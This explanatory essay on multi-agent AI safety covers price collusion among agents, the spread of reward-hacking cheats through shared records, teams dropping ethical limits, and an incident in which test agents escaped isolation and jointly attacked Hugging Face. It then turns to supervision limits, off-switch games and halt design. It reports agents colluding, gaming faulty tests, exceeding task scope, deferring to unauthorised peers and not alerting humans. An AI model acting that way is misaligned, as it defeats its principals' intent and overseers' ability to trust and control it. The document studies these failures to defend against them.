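Agents with conflicting orders interfere with each other, but agents can also collude, meaning they cooperate in ways their principals did not want and would forbid. Collusion can arise without anyone ordering it, and the agents may not need to exchange messages. Cheating can spread in a similar way, from one agent to the next, through work they can all see.

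### Sellers that stopped competing

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, where they all bought goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

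Some arithmetic shows why the sellers didn't need to talk. Suppose the goods cost 10, four sellers all charge 15, and 100 customers divide evenly between them. Each seller earns 125 a round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 wins all the customers and earns 499 that round, but if the others see the new price and sell at cost from then on, it earns nothing more. Sharing the market for four rounds earns 500, so undercutting pays only if fewer than four rounds remain. With eight sellers, it pays if fewer than eight remain. The sellers need only a public price list to notice a cut and punish it.

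Economists found this problem in much simpler programs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated trial-and-error pricing programs. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that cut its price, although they could not communicate and nobody had designed them to collude. This took a very long period of learning, whereas Anthropic's agents needed three rounds, presumably because language models have already been trained on text about cartels.

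The game favoured collusion because every seller had the same costs and the same aim. Real sellers differ more, which makes a common price harder to find. But a real company might also tell its agents to "maximise profit". It may even be pleased with the results until a competition authority investigates, so it needs to explicitly forbid price-fixing.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on cheating in teams of programming agents, with 20,111 agents in total, and wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Every agent got a problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report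 the fault. Agents that cheated by writing code to pass the test anyway were reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents shared a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the software had accepted it. A third of them cheated in the first round, when this record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received this sentence. Team agents with an empty record but without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

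Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, nearly every agent that saw it cheated too.

| What the agent saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but 1 of 172 | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

These figures come from three experiments on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Rejection clearly helped, but a third of the agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had almost always failed review.

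Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission, since they copied an identical cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. The other is that a cheat shows agents a method. Every honest solution in the record had failed, while the cheat passed the test, and a rejected cheat shows the method just as well as an accepted one. Even anonymous cheating code raised cheating among single agents from 4 to 12 of 60.

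Cheating also spread when nothing in the record marked it as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

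A large team will probably produce a first cheat by itself. If each of forty agents has a 7% chance of cheating and they decide independently, at least one cheats with probability

1 − 0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Copies of one model tend to make the same decisions, so the true figure for the online shop's team would be lower, but when cheating did occur, more agents would cheat at once. Suppose one of the shop's tests checks for last year's delivery charge, so the correct new checkout always fails it. One agent makes the checkout return the old charge whenever it detects the test order, the orchestrator marks the test as passed, and other testers copy the trick. By five in the morning every test has passed, which meets one of the conditions for erasing the old data.

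The size of the effect depends on the model. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That ranking may not hold elsewhere. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

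### Teams that behave worse than their members

A team can also overlook a limit without any agent copying a cheat. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles, using 12 tasks in which ethical behaviour would cost money.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and a real lender had pursued them by discriminating against borrowers. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories were more popular. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for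 sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

AI judges scored the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics score used principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. For the software, Shen and colleagues measured either views and the share of false stories, or cost and the share of missed sepsis cases. They converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1.

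On average, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better at business and worse at ethics than a single agent on the same model. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also scored the teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents sometimes refused the job, which earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap.

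Shen and colleagues looked for the cause in the transcripts and found that managers had split the work into narrow parts and left the ethical limits out of the instructions for each part. An agent that only had to project revenue seldom asked whether the plan was fair, whereas an agent working alone could see the whole plan. When agents did object by email, the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one of the software runs, an agent asked a teammate to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The teammate had built a more balanced strategy itself but approved the request without comment.

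This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments in which limits weakened at each handover, but it comes from reading transcripts rather than from changing one feature of a team at a time. The results also changed considerably with a newer model. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
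|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between teams and single agents nearly closed in two of the three settings, but the teams' business advantage also disappeared. The older teams may have been more effective there largely because they ignored the limits. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, so not every model behaves worse in a team. Both Claude models are now old, but the news task suggests that a better-behaved model will not always make a better-behaved team.

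### A command structure that nobody ordered

In July 2026, a large group of agents built their own command structure. To test how well its models could break into software, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board. By 13 July, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of how they organised themselves is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

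Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass, mostly information about how OpenAI marked the test, but the attack did not improve their scores.

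The agent that started the board began by asking for ideas. About ten hours later, it handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

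The agents also made rules. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another, and named owners for things they shared. When one shared file disappeared and its owner had stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown to give others time to veto, then replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky step and took their silence as consent. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began to sign messages.

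Much of this resembled military command, except that nobody at the top had any authority. The agents followed whoever had useful knowledge and plenty of budget left. Once the attack was under way, other agents, including the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, took over most of the coordination. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had the right to give orders.

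OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because its task did not cover an attack on an outside company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent welcomed this as "GO authorization" and carried on. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that knew the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents left the board because they considered the hacking unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent actually did.

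### Did their training make them defer to one another?

OpenAI trains some of its models to hand work to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes that the unauthorised communication began as a "generalization from multi-agent training", meaning that agents carried the habit over into settings where they should have worked alone. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI also thinks training agents to serve an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. This is plausible, because an agent that has always received its tasks from another agent has had little practice in checking whether the sender has any authority.

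The evidence that agents joined out of obedience to their peers is suggestive at best. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. But attempts to tamper with the surroundings also rose during that run, so the model was learning other bad behaviour besides obedience to peers. Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers recorded an interest in how the test was marked for 97 agents, and an assignment or division of labour for only 25. Many agents may therefore have joined because it seemed useful, regardless of who asked.

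A good test would train two otherwise identical models, one with practice as a subagent and one without, and give both the same requests from strangers. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also coordinated with agents in separate test runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, so this incident doesn't settle the question either.

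We also can't tell from the incident how often agents would behave like this in normal use, because the tests ran without OpenAI's customer safeguards or its monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. In later experiments, the software and instructions from its customer products made agents over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it could make this claim only after studying what to look for.

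Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on the questions to investigate, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The figures for messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' goals.

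### Keeping agents apart

An agent can't copy a cheat that it never sees, so the simplest precaution is to remove any channel that the work doesn't need. Separating successive jobs also helps. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The shop could therefore start a new agent for each stage of the move and give it the notes but not the whole conversation.

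Agents are hard to keep separate when they look for ways to communicate. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board at the start of July, without its security leaders realising what it was, and agents built a new one within days. The company is now putting several independent barriers around such tests, so that a single flaw isn't enough to let agents out.

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for using barriers to make violations impossible rather than training agents not to choose them. Training can punish only detected violations, so it can't distinguish an agent that always obeys from one that obeys whenever it might be observed. The Hugging Face attack shows the weakness of this advice, since a barrier works only until an agent finds a flaw in it.

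In a market, agents may collude just by watching each other's listed prices. If the shop's owner buys server capacity from suppliers whose agents bid against one another, the owner can ask for sealed bids and keep the losing prices secret. The suppliers then find it harder to detect and punish one that undercuts the others. This effect follows from the arithmetic of the four sellers, though nobody has tested it in Anthropic's game.

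### Mixing models

Anthropic links the collusion in its pricing game to how similarly agents behave when they run on the same model. A seller running on a different model might not collude. A team that mixes models might also include an agent like Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test while agents on other models were copying the cheat.

So far this is only an argument. Vaid tested each model separately, so the results don't show what would happen in a team that mixed them. Two different OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so using different models from one company didn't prevent it. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, and they may well all have learned that price wars hurt profits.

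The case for using a different model to monitor the team is stronger. Anderson recommends choosing monitors from another model family, because whatever leads the agents astray could also mislead a monitor that is a copy of them. For the shop, this means adding one outside reviewer instead of replacing half the team.

### Refusing to reward a cheat

Having work accepted did more than anything else to spread cheating in Vaid's experiments, so the check for acceptance has to be hard to cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. In the shop's case, the orchestrator would count a checkout test as passed only if the checkout also handled orders that no tester had seen. Vaid did not test this remedy, and hidden tests can be faulty too.

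Catching a cheat later is less effective. After the note about the audit, 68% of agents still cheated, and after the AI reviewer's rejections, 34% did. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might help, because it would remove the method as well as the permission, but nobody has tested that yet either. The engineer would need a private copy, because deleting the only evidence would make it harder to find out what happened.

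Telling agents that a test is broken reduces cheating in some models. Adding a note above an accepted cheat to explain that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents also need an honest way to finish when they can't complete a task. OpenAI is training its models to recognise impossible tasks and rewarding them for stopping safely. An orchestrator can apply the same idea without training by marking "test is faulty, stopped" as a good result.

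### A duty to report

Warnings from honest agents can reduce cheating if they come early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, a second warning cut it from 12 of 80 to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A warning also made hardly any difference when an honest agent attached it as a note to its own work in the record.

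All these warnings went to other agents. The attack on Hugging Face shows how little we can rely on agents to tell a person. Some of the agents that thought about reporting decided it was not their task, and others saw nobody they could tell. A company can fix both problems by making reporting a duty in every agent's instructions and giving agents a way to report outside the team. It is unknown whether this would have changed anything in July. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that saw most of it had little reason to report it. A company should therefore also give this duty to an agent that has no test to pass.

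A report has to reach someone who can act on it. Vaid cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported cheating to their group but had no way to stop it. The shop's reports should go to a log that the team can't edit. Any report about the erasure should also block the erasure and wake the engineer.

### Good teamwork without collusion

The attack on Hugging Face was made possible by abilities that a principal wants in a team. The agents divided work, wrote useful notes for their successors, waited when asked and helped others even when this somewhat disadvantaged them. Training agents to be suspicious also carries risks. Anderson recounts that Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and also trained it in business. In a simulated market of competing vending businesses, Claude then lied, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. The behaviour disappeared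 when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

A more precise aim is to teach agents whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. An agent trained this way could still work closely with its orchestrator, but it would not act on a "GO" from a stranger. The approach fails if the orchestrator gives a bad order, and it does little to stop agents from copying a cheat they find in a shared record, because the cheat is not an instruction.

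Agents can treat a teammate's messages as information to check, and take orders only from those with the authority to give them. A complete ban on messages that nobody ordered would go too far, because it would also silence the honest agents whose warnings worked so well. In the shop, the tester that finds the outdated delivery charge should be free to warn all the others, but only the engineer may decide that the test no longer counts.

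## Supervising the team and stopping it

Most of the safeguards in the online shop's plan depend on the engineer, who approves the erasure, rules on faulty tests and settles conflicts that the agents can't. If the team is going wrong and no agent reports it, the engineer is also the last person who might notice. One person has limited attention for all this and can't do any of it while asleep.

### How many agents one person can follow

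Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps doing useful work while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it before turning to the next one. Then

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

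Suppose each of the shop's agents can work for 20 minutes before someone has to check it, and each check takes 2 minutes. While one agent works alone, the engineer can check ten others, so the fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11. Even an engineer who stayed awake all night could follow only 11 agents. To follow 40, the engineer would need agents that can work for 78 minutes between checks, or checks that take about 31 seconds.

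The "+ 1" assumes that an agent keeps working while it is being checked. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, omits the "+ 1" and divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. That formula would give 10 if the shop's agents stood idle during checks.

In practice, people manage fewer robots. Olsen and Wood gave volunteers 18 simulated robots to search a maze. On average, 1.5 were active when the robots were the simplest type, and 5.1 when they could plan a path around nearby obstacles. The average rose to 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. People often redirected a robot before it got stuck, because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common formulas overestimate for this reason. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, but the number a person manages also depends on how long they think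 a robot can work alone.

Checks also take longer in a larger team, because the person has to work out which agent needs attention and recall what it was doing. If each agent in the team adds six seconds to every check, the engineer's limit drops from 11 agents to about 8.

For agents, neglect time should mean the time before an agent could do serious damage. As the flooded job queue showed, this may be much shorter than the time before it stops being useful. The formula also assumes that agents need help at different times. If all forty hit the same fault at once, as copies of one model may well do, the last one waits 78 minutes for its check to begin.

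### Relations between subordinates

Fan-out treats each agent as a separate job. V. A. Graicunas, a management theorist, counted the relations between subordinates as well, in a chapter of Gulick, Urwick and colleagues' *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone, which makes two relations. He also deals with each in the other's presence, which makes two more, and has to consider what each thinks of the other, which brings the total to six. With n subordinates, the total is

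n(2ⁿ/2 + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Relations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 44 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 6 | 222 |
| 11 | 11,374 |
| 40 | about 22 trillion |

Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five direct subordinates, and preferably four. He made an exception for work in which subordinates rarely affect one another. A British general in the First World War had six, but three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

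The count includes every possible relation, and most of those 22 trillion would never matter. The exception is more useful for the shop. Agents copying separate databases affect one another only through the data link, so the fan-out of 11 is a fair guide for them. Agents testing the new site depend on one another's results, and the engineer may be able to follow only four or five of them. A designer can also remove relations by closing channels between agents, whereas an employer can't stop coworkers from talking to one another.

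The engineer could instead supervise only the orchestrator, but would then see only the orchestrator's account of the other agents. Checking the original records at random would partly fix this. If four of the forty agents have gone wrong and the engineer examines five at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty agent is 43%. Four separate rounds raise it to 89%. At two minutes per agent, each round takes ten minutes, so a person who is awake can do one every hour.

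### Approving, watching and setting limits

When a person is "in the loop", an agent must wait for their approval before each action. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, but lets the agents carry on until something looks wrong. The alternative to both is to decide in advance what the agents may do and have software enforce it.

Approving every action soon overwhelms the supervisor. If each of forty agents asked once every five minutes, a request would arrive every 7.5 seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

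That figure alone doesn't show that people approve carelessly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who approves 970 may have refused all ten harmful requests and twenty harmless ones, or may have refused thirty harmless requests and approved all ten harmful ones. To know how well its staff review requests, a company has to count the harmful ones they approve. Anthropic checked this before it changed the default to a mode in which software decides on most actions, and reports that this mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. It compared the software with how people actually review requests, including when they are tired.

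As users gain experience, they shift from approving an agent's actions towards watching it work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users let the agent run for longer but interrupted it more often. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. These people were mostly at their desks with a task they understood, so their habits are weak evidence of how one engineer would supervise forty agents at night.

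Supervisors also need to be able to see what agents are doing. None of the agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board told a person about it, so a supervisor who relies on agents to report their own activity may not learn of a problem until the damage is done.

Limits set in advance need no attention during the night and apply to forty agents as easily as to four, but somebody has to think of them first. The shop can use all three methods. Preset limits can govern the copying, the engineer can get up to watch the switch to the new site, and only the erasure needs explicit approval.

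### Four views of human control

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, want to put the commander's intent into the software. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense in May 2026, they argue that human approval of a strike comes too late, because by then algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person a narrow set of options. But requiring approval for every intermediate step would lose the speed that made AI attractive.

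In their model, an agent's behaviour is a mixture of slow and fast parts. Intent, policy and long-term aims change slowly, while reactions to events change fast. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. In the shop, the preference for opening late over losing an order would keep its full weight all night. The agents might have a lot of freedom to improvise during the copying and almost none during the switch.

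The best objection is that a limit can stay in place after it has stopped restraining the team. Han and Boyle distinguish what creates a team's ability from what sustains it and what permits it to have effects. A limit on what creates the ability stops working once the agents no longer need that source, as when delivery agents keep using old routes. Han and Boyle propose that the supervisor test a replacement limit and put it into effect before the old one fails. Someone must therefore keep checking the limits, so building intent into the software doesn't remove the need for supervision. Annett and Giordano also offer no experiment showing that their weights would capture what a commander means.

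Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), he describes running dozens of agents in his basement that look for underpriced computer hardware under orders that state his intent. He proposes year-long trials in which ten people command a unit whose other members are all agents. The trials would start with intelligence and cyber operations and exclude lethal force. The armed forces would certify agents for particular missions and record how many subagents those agents created and how many orders no human wrote.

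Nichols concedes that answerability doesn't pass down to agents as it does to people, and that agents with the same weights can fail together. He argues that a human commander must therefore own the whole risk. But the commander may not be able to control that risk, because Nichols wants agents to carry on within their commander's intent when communications fail, and an agent that is cut off can't receive an order to stop. His answer again relies on limits set in advance, in this case stated conditions for aborting. His evidence comes from a hobby that, as he says, only he audits.

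Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms. He thinks a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that the potential for mischief grows beyond that number. He doesn't derive this figure, but it is close to the shop's fan-out.

The 10,000 agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem are an argument against a ban, because a computer could check their proof without anyone following the agents. The number of agents is also a poor measure of danger. Three agents with incompatible orders sabotaged one another on a server, and a company could evade a limit of nine by running a thousand groups of nine. Davenport can reply that even the mathematical success left a doubt, since OpenAI couldn't rule out that its agents had used a researcher's private data. In *AI agents could break the open web*, Jung, Avin and Strait (2026) prefer a new online infrastructure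 that would track what agents do and govern what they may do. This would address conduct directly, but the infrastructure hasn't been built yet.

Lacey (2026) takes the most extreme opposing view. In *Humanity's Last Order*, he predicts that once AI matches people at every cognitive task, any armed force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose to one that doesn't. He thinks slowing down to let a person intervene would be fatal. This is a forecast about war between two such forces, and it assumes that the faster side's AI still does what its commanders want. It is a serious objection to human intervention during a battle, but a much weaker one to automatic stops. It hardly applies where delay does little harm, as in a shop that can open late.

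### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so the article doesn't generally require people to approve every action.

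The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Moving an online shop would probably not count as high-risk even then, but the safe-state requirement is worth adopting voluntarily.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A system must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Operators must have clear ways to switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

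Annett and Giordano read the directive as requiring human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force, and complain that it doesn't explain how to provide that involvement. Its wording allows a commander to exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where and when a weapon may operate. According to Nichols, a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the rules so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover most teams of AI agents, including any that the armed forces use for office work.

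### Agents that would each accept a stop

Supervisors need a way to stop the team, and a stop button is useful only if the agents don't interfere with it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed why an agent that wants to serve a person might choose to be corrigible.

Suppose an agent believes that a repair has a 60% chance of saving the shop €10,000 and a 40% chance of costing the shop €10,000. If the agent acts at once, it expects a gain of €2,000. If it first asks a person who knows which outcome will occur, it expects a gain of €6,000, because that person will allow the repair only when it helps. Asking raises the expected gain because the agent is uncertain about the outcome.

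People also make mistakes, which makes asking less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out when a single agent should still ask. Let μ be the benefit it expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that benefit (a standard deviation, with beliefs that follow a bell curve) and β a measure of how erratically the person chooses. The agent prefers to wait for the person as long as

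|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent that is confident enough in its own judgement, compared with its uncertainty and the person's reliability, stops asking.

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and can launch it by overriding the manager's off switch, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget 40 to 60 between them, and the joint benefit is 0.4 times the first campaign's benefit plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects a benefit of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5. Because 0.48 is below it, either agent would wait if the other had scrapped its campaign.

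The table gives the benefit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects slightly more from acting (0.41) than from waiting (0.39). If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also expects more from acting (0.10) than from waiting (0.03). Neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone only when both override the switch. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited.

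Each agent sees a risk that, if it waits, the manager will mistakenly run only the other campaign, and it can remove that risk by launching its own. Neither agent is trying to avoid supervision as such. Each agent's choice depends on how much it thinks launching would add to whatever the other agent does. If campaign 2 runs anyway, agent 1 expects campaign 1 to add 0.38. Splitting the budget has also reduced the uncertainty, so the threshold for waiting has dropped to 0.16.

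When the benefits add up, agents that would each wait alone also wait together, however many there are. A small departure from additive benefits can be enough to change this. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own campaign expects it to add 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5.

This is a mathematical result about what rational agents would do, and it involved no tests of AI models. The agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate and answer to one human overseer. They share the same true payoff but hold different beliefs about it, and each knows what the other believes. The overseer knows the true payoff but sometimes chooses badly. If the overseer always chose the best option, waiting would never be worse than acting, because it would only add options. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski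 and Bishop, 2025) presents an earlier model in which joint acceptance of supervision also depends on the agents' beliefs about their task and the overseer's reliability. Counterintuitively, an agent in that model sometimes sought more supervision as the overseer became less reliable.

An agent may also skip asking because it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent with code to delete files. The agent knows which version of the operating system the code is for, but only the user knows which version is running. Code for the older version fails harmlessly on the newer one, so the agent may do best to run that code without asking and ask only about code for the newer version. The shop can weaken this incentive by having agents send what they know along with each question.

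Two of the shop's agents could end up like the advertisers. Suppose each has a plan to fix the checkout, both need the same test machine, and each thinks the other's plan is harmful. Each agent would wait for the engineer when tested alone, but together they might both go ahead. One remedy that follows from the model is to let agents agree to wait and to give the engineer better information. A firmer solution is to make the switch impossible to override, just as the block on deletion makes the erasure impossible.

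### A five-second pause in 2010

Even a team that never resists being stopped can act too fast for a person to stop it in time. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report that September by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

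This limit didn't stop the program from overwhelming the buyers, although it looked cautious because it kept the program's sales to a small share of market trading. High-speed trading programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The rising volume let the selling program sell faster, although few remaining buyers were holding on to the contracts. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, including 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

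At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software automatically paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and people still dispute what started the fall. But a person could hardly have understood the problem in five seconds. The stop itself ran at machine speed, which answers part of Lacey's objection.

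The pause covered only the futures. Many firms' trading programs had also stopped, for separate reasons, which left few buyers for individual shares. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Stopping parts of a system separately can therefore make things worse. If the shop's payment agents stop while the checkout stays open, the site will keep taking payments that no agent matches to orders.

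### What a halt has to settle

The shop needs two kinds of halt. A short automatic pause can respond to warning signs such as a flood of requests or a data link that is nearly full. It should trigger easily, because ten false alarms of one minute each would use up only ten minutes of a six-hour night. A full halt stops the whole move until a person has looked at it. The engineer, the orchestrator or any agent that finds evidence of lost data can start a full halt, but only the engineer can end it.

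A stop order also has to reach every agent. Logan Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, points out that a stop built into the orchestrator doesn't reach subagents it has already sent out, so they may keep working. The shop can instead have central software send a "continue" signal every minute and require each agent to have a fresh one before it changes anything. An agent that receives no signal then stops, even if the engineer can't reach it or doesn't know it exists. The drawback is that a broken network also stops the team, so the shop must choose a safe state to stop in at every stage.

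| Stage | Safe state after a full halt | Before work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | No more writing; unfinished copies carry the mark "incomplete" | Software compares the copies with the originals |
| Testing | No new test orders; results stay on record | Agents repeat any test that the halt interrupted |
| Switch, before the new site takes an order | New checkout closed, old one open | The engineer confirms that both sites agree |
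| Switch, after the new site takes an order | Both checkouts closed, all orders kept | The engineer matches orders and payments from both sites |
| Erasure | No more deletion | The engineer checks what is gone and approves the rest afresh |

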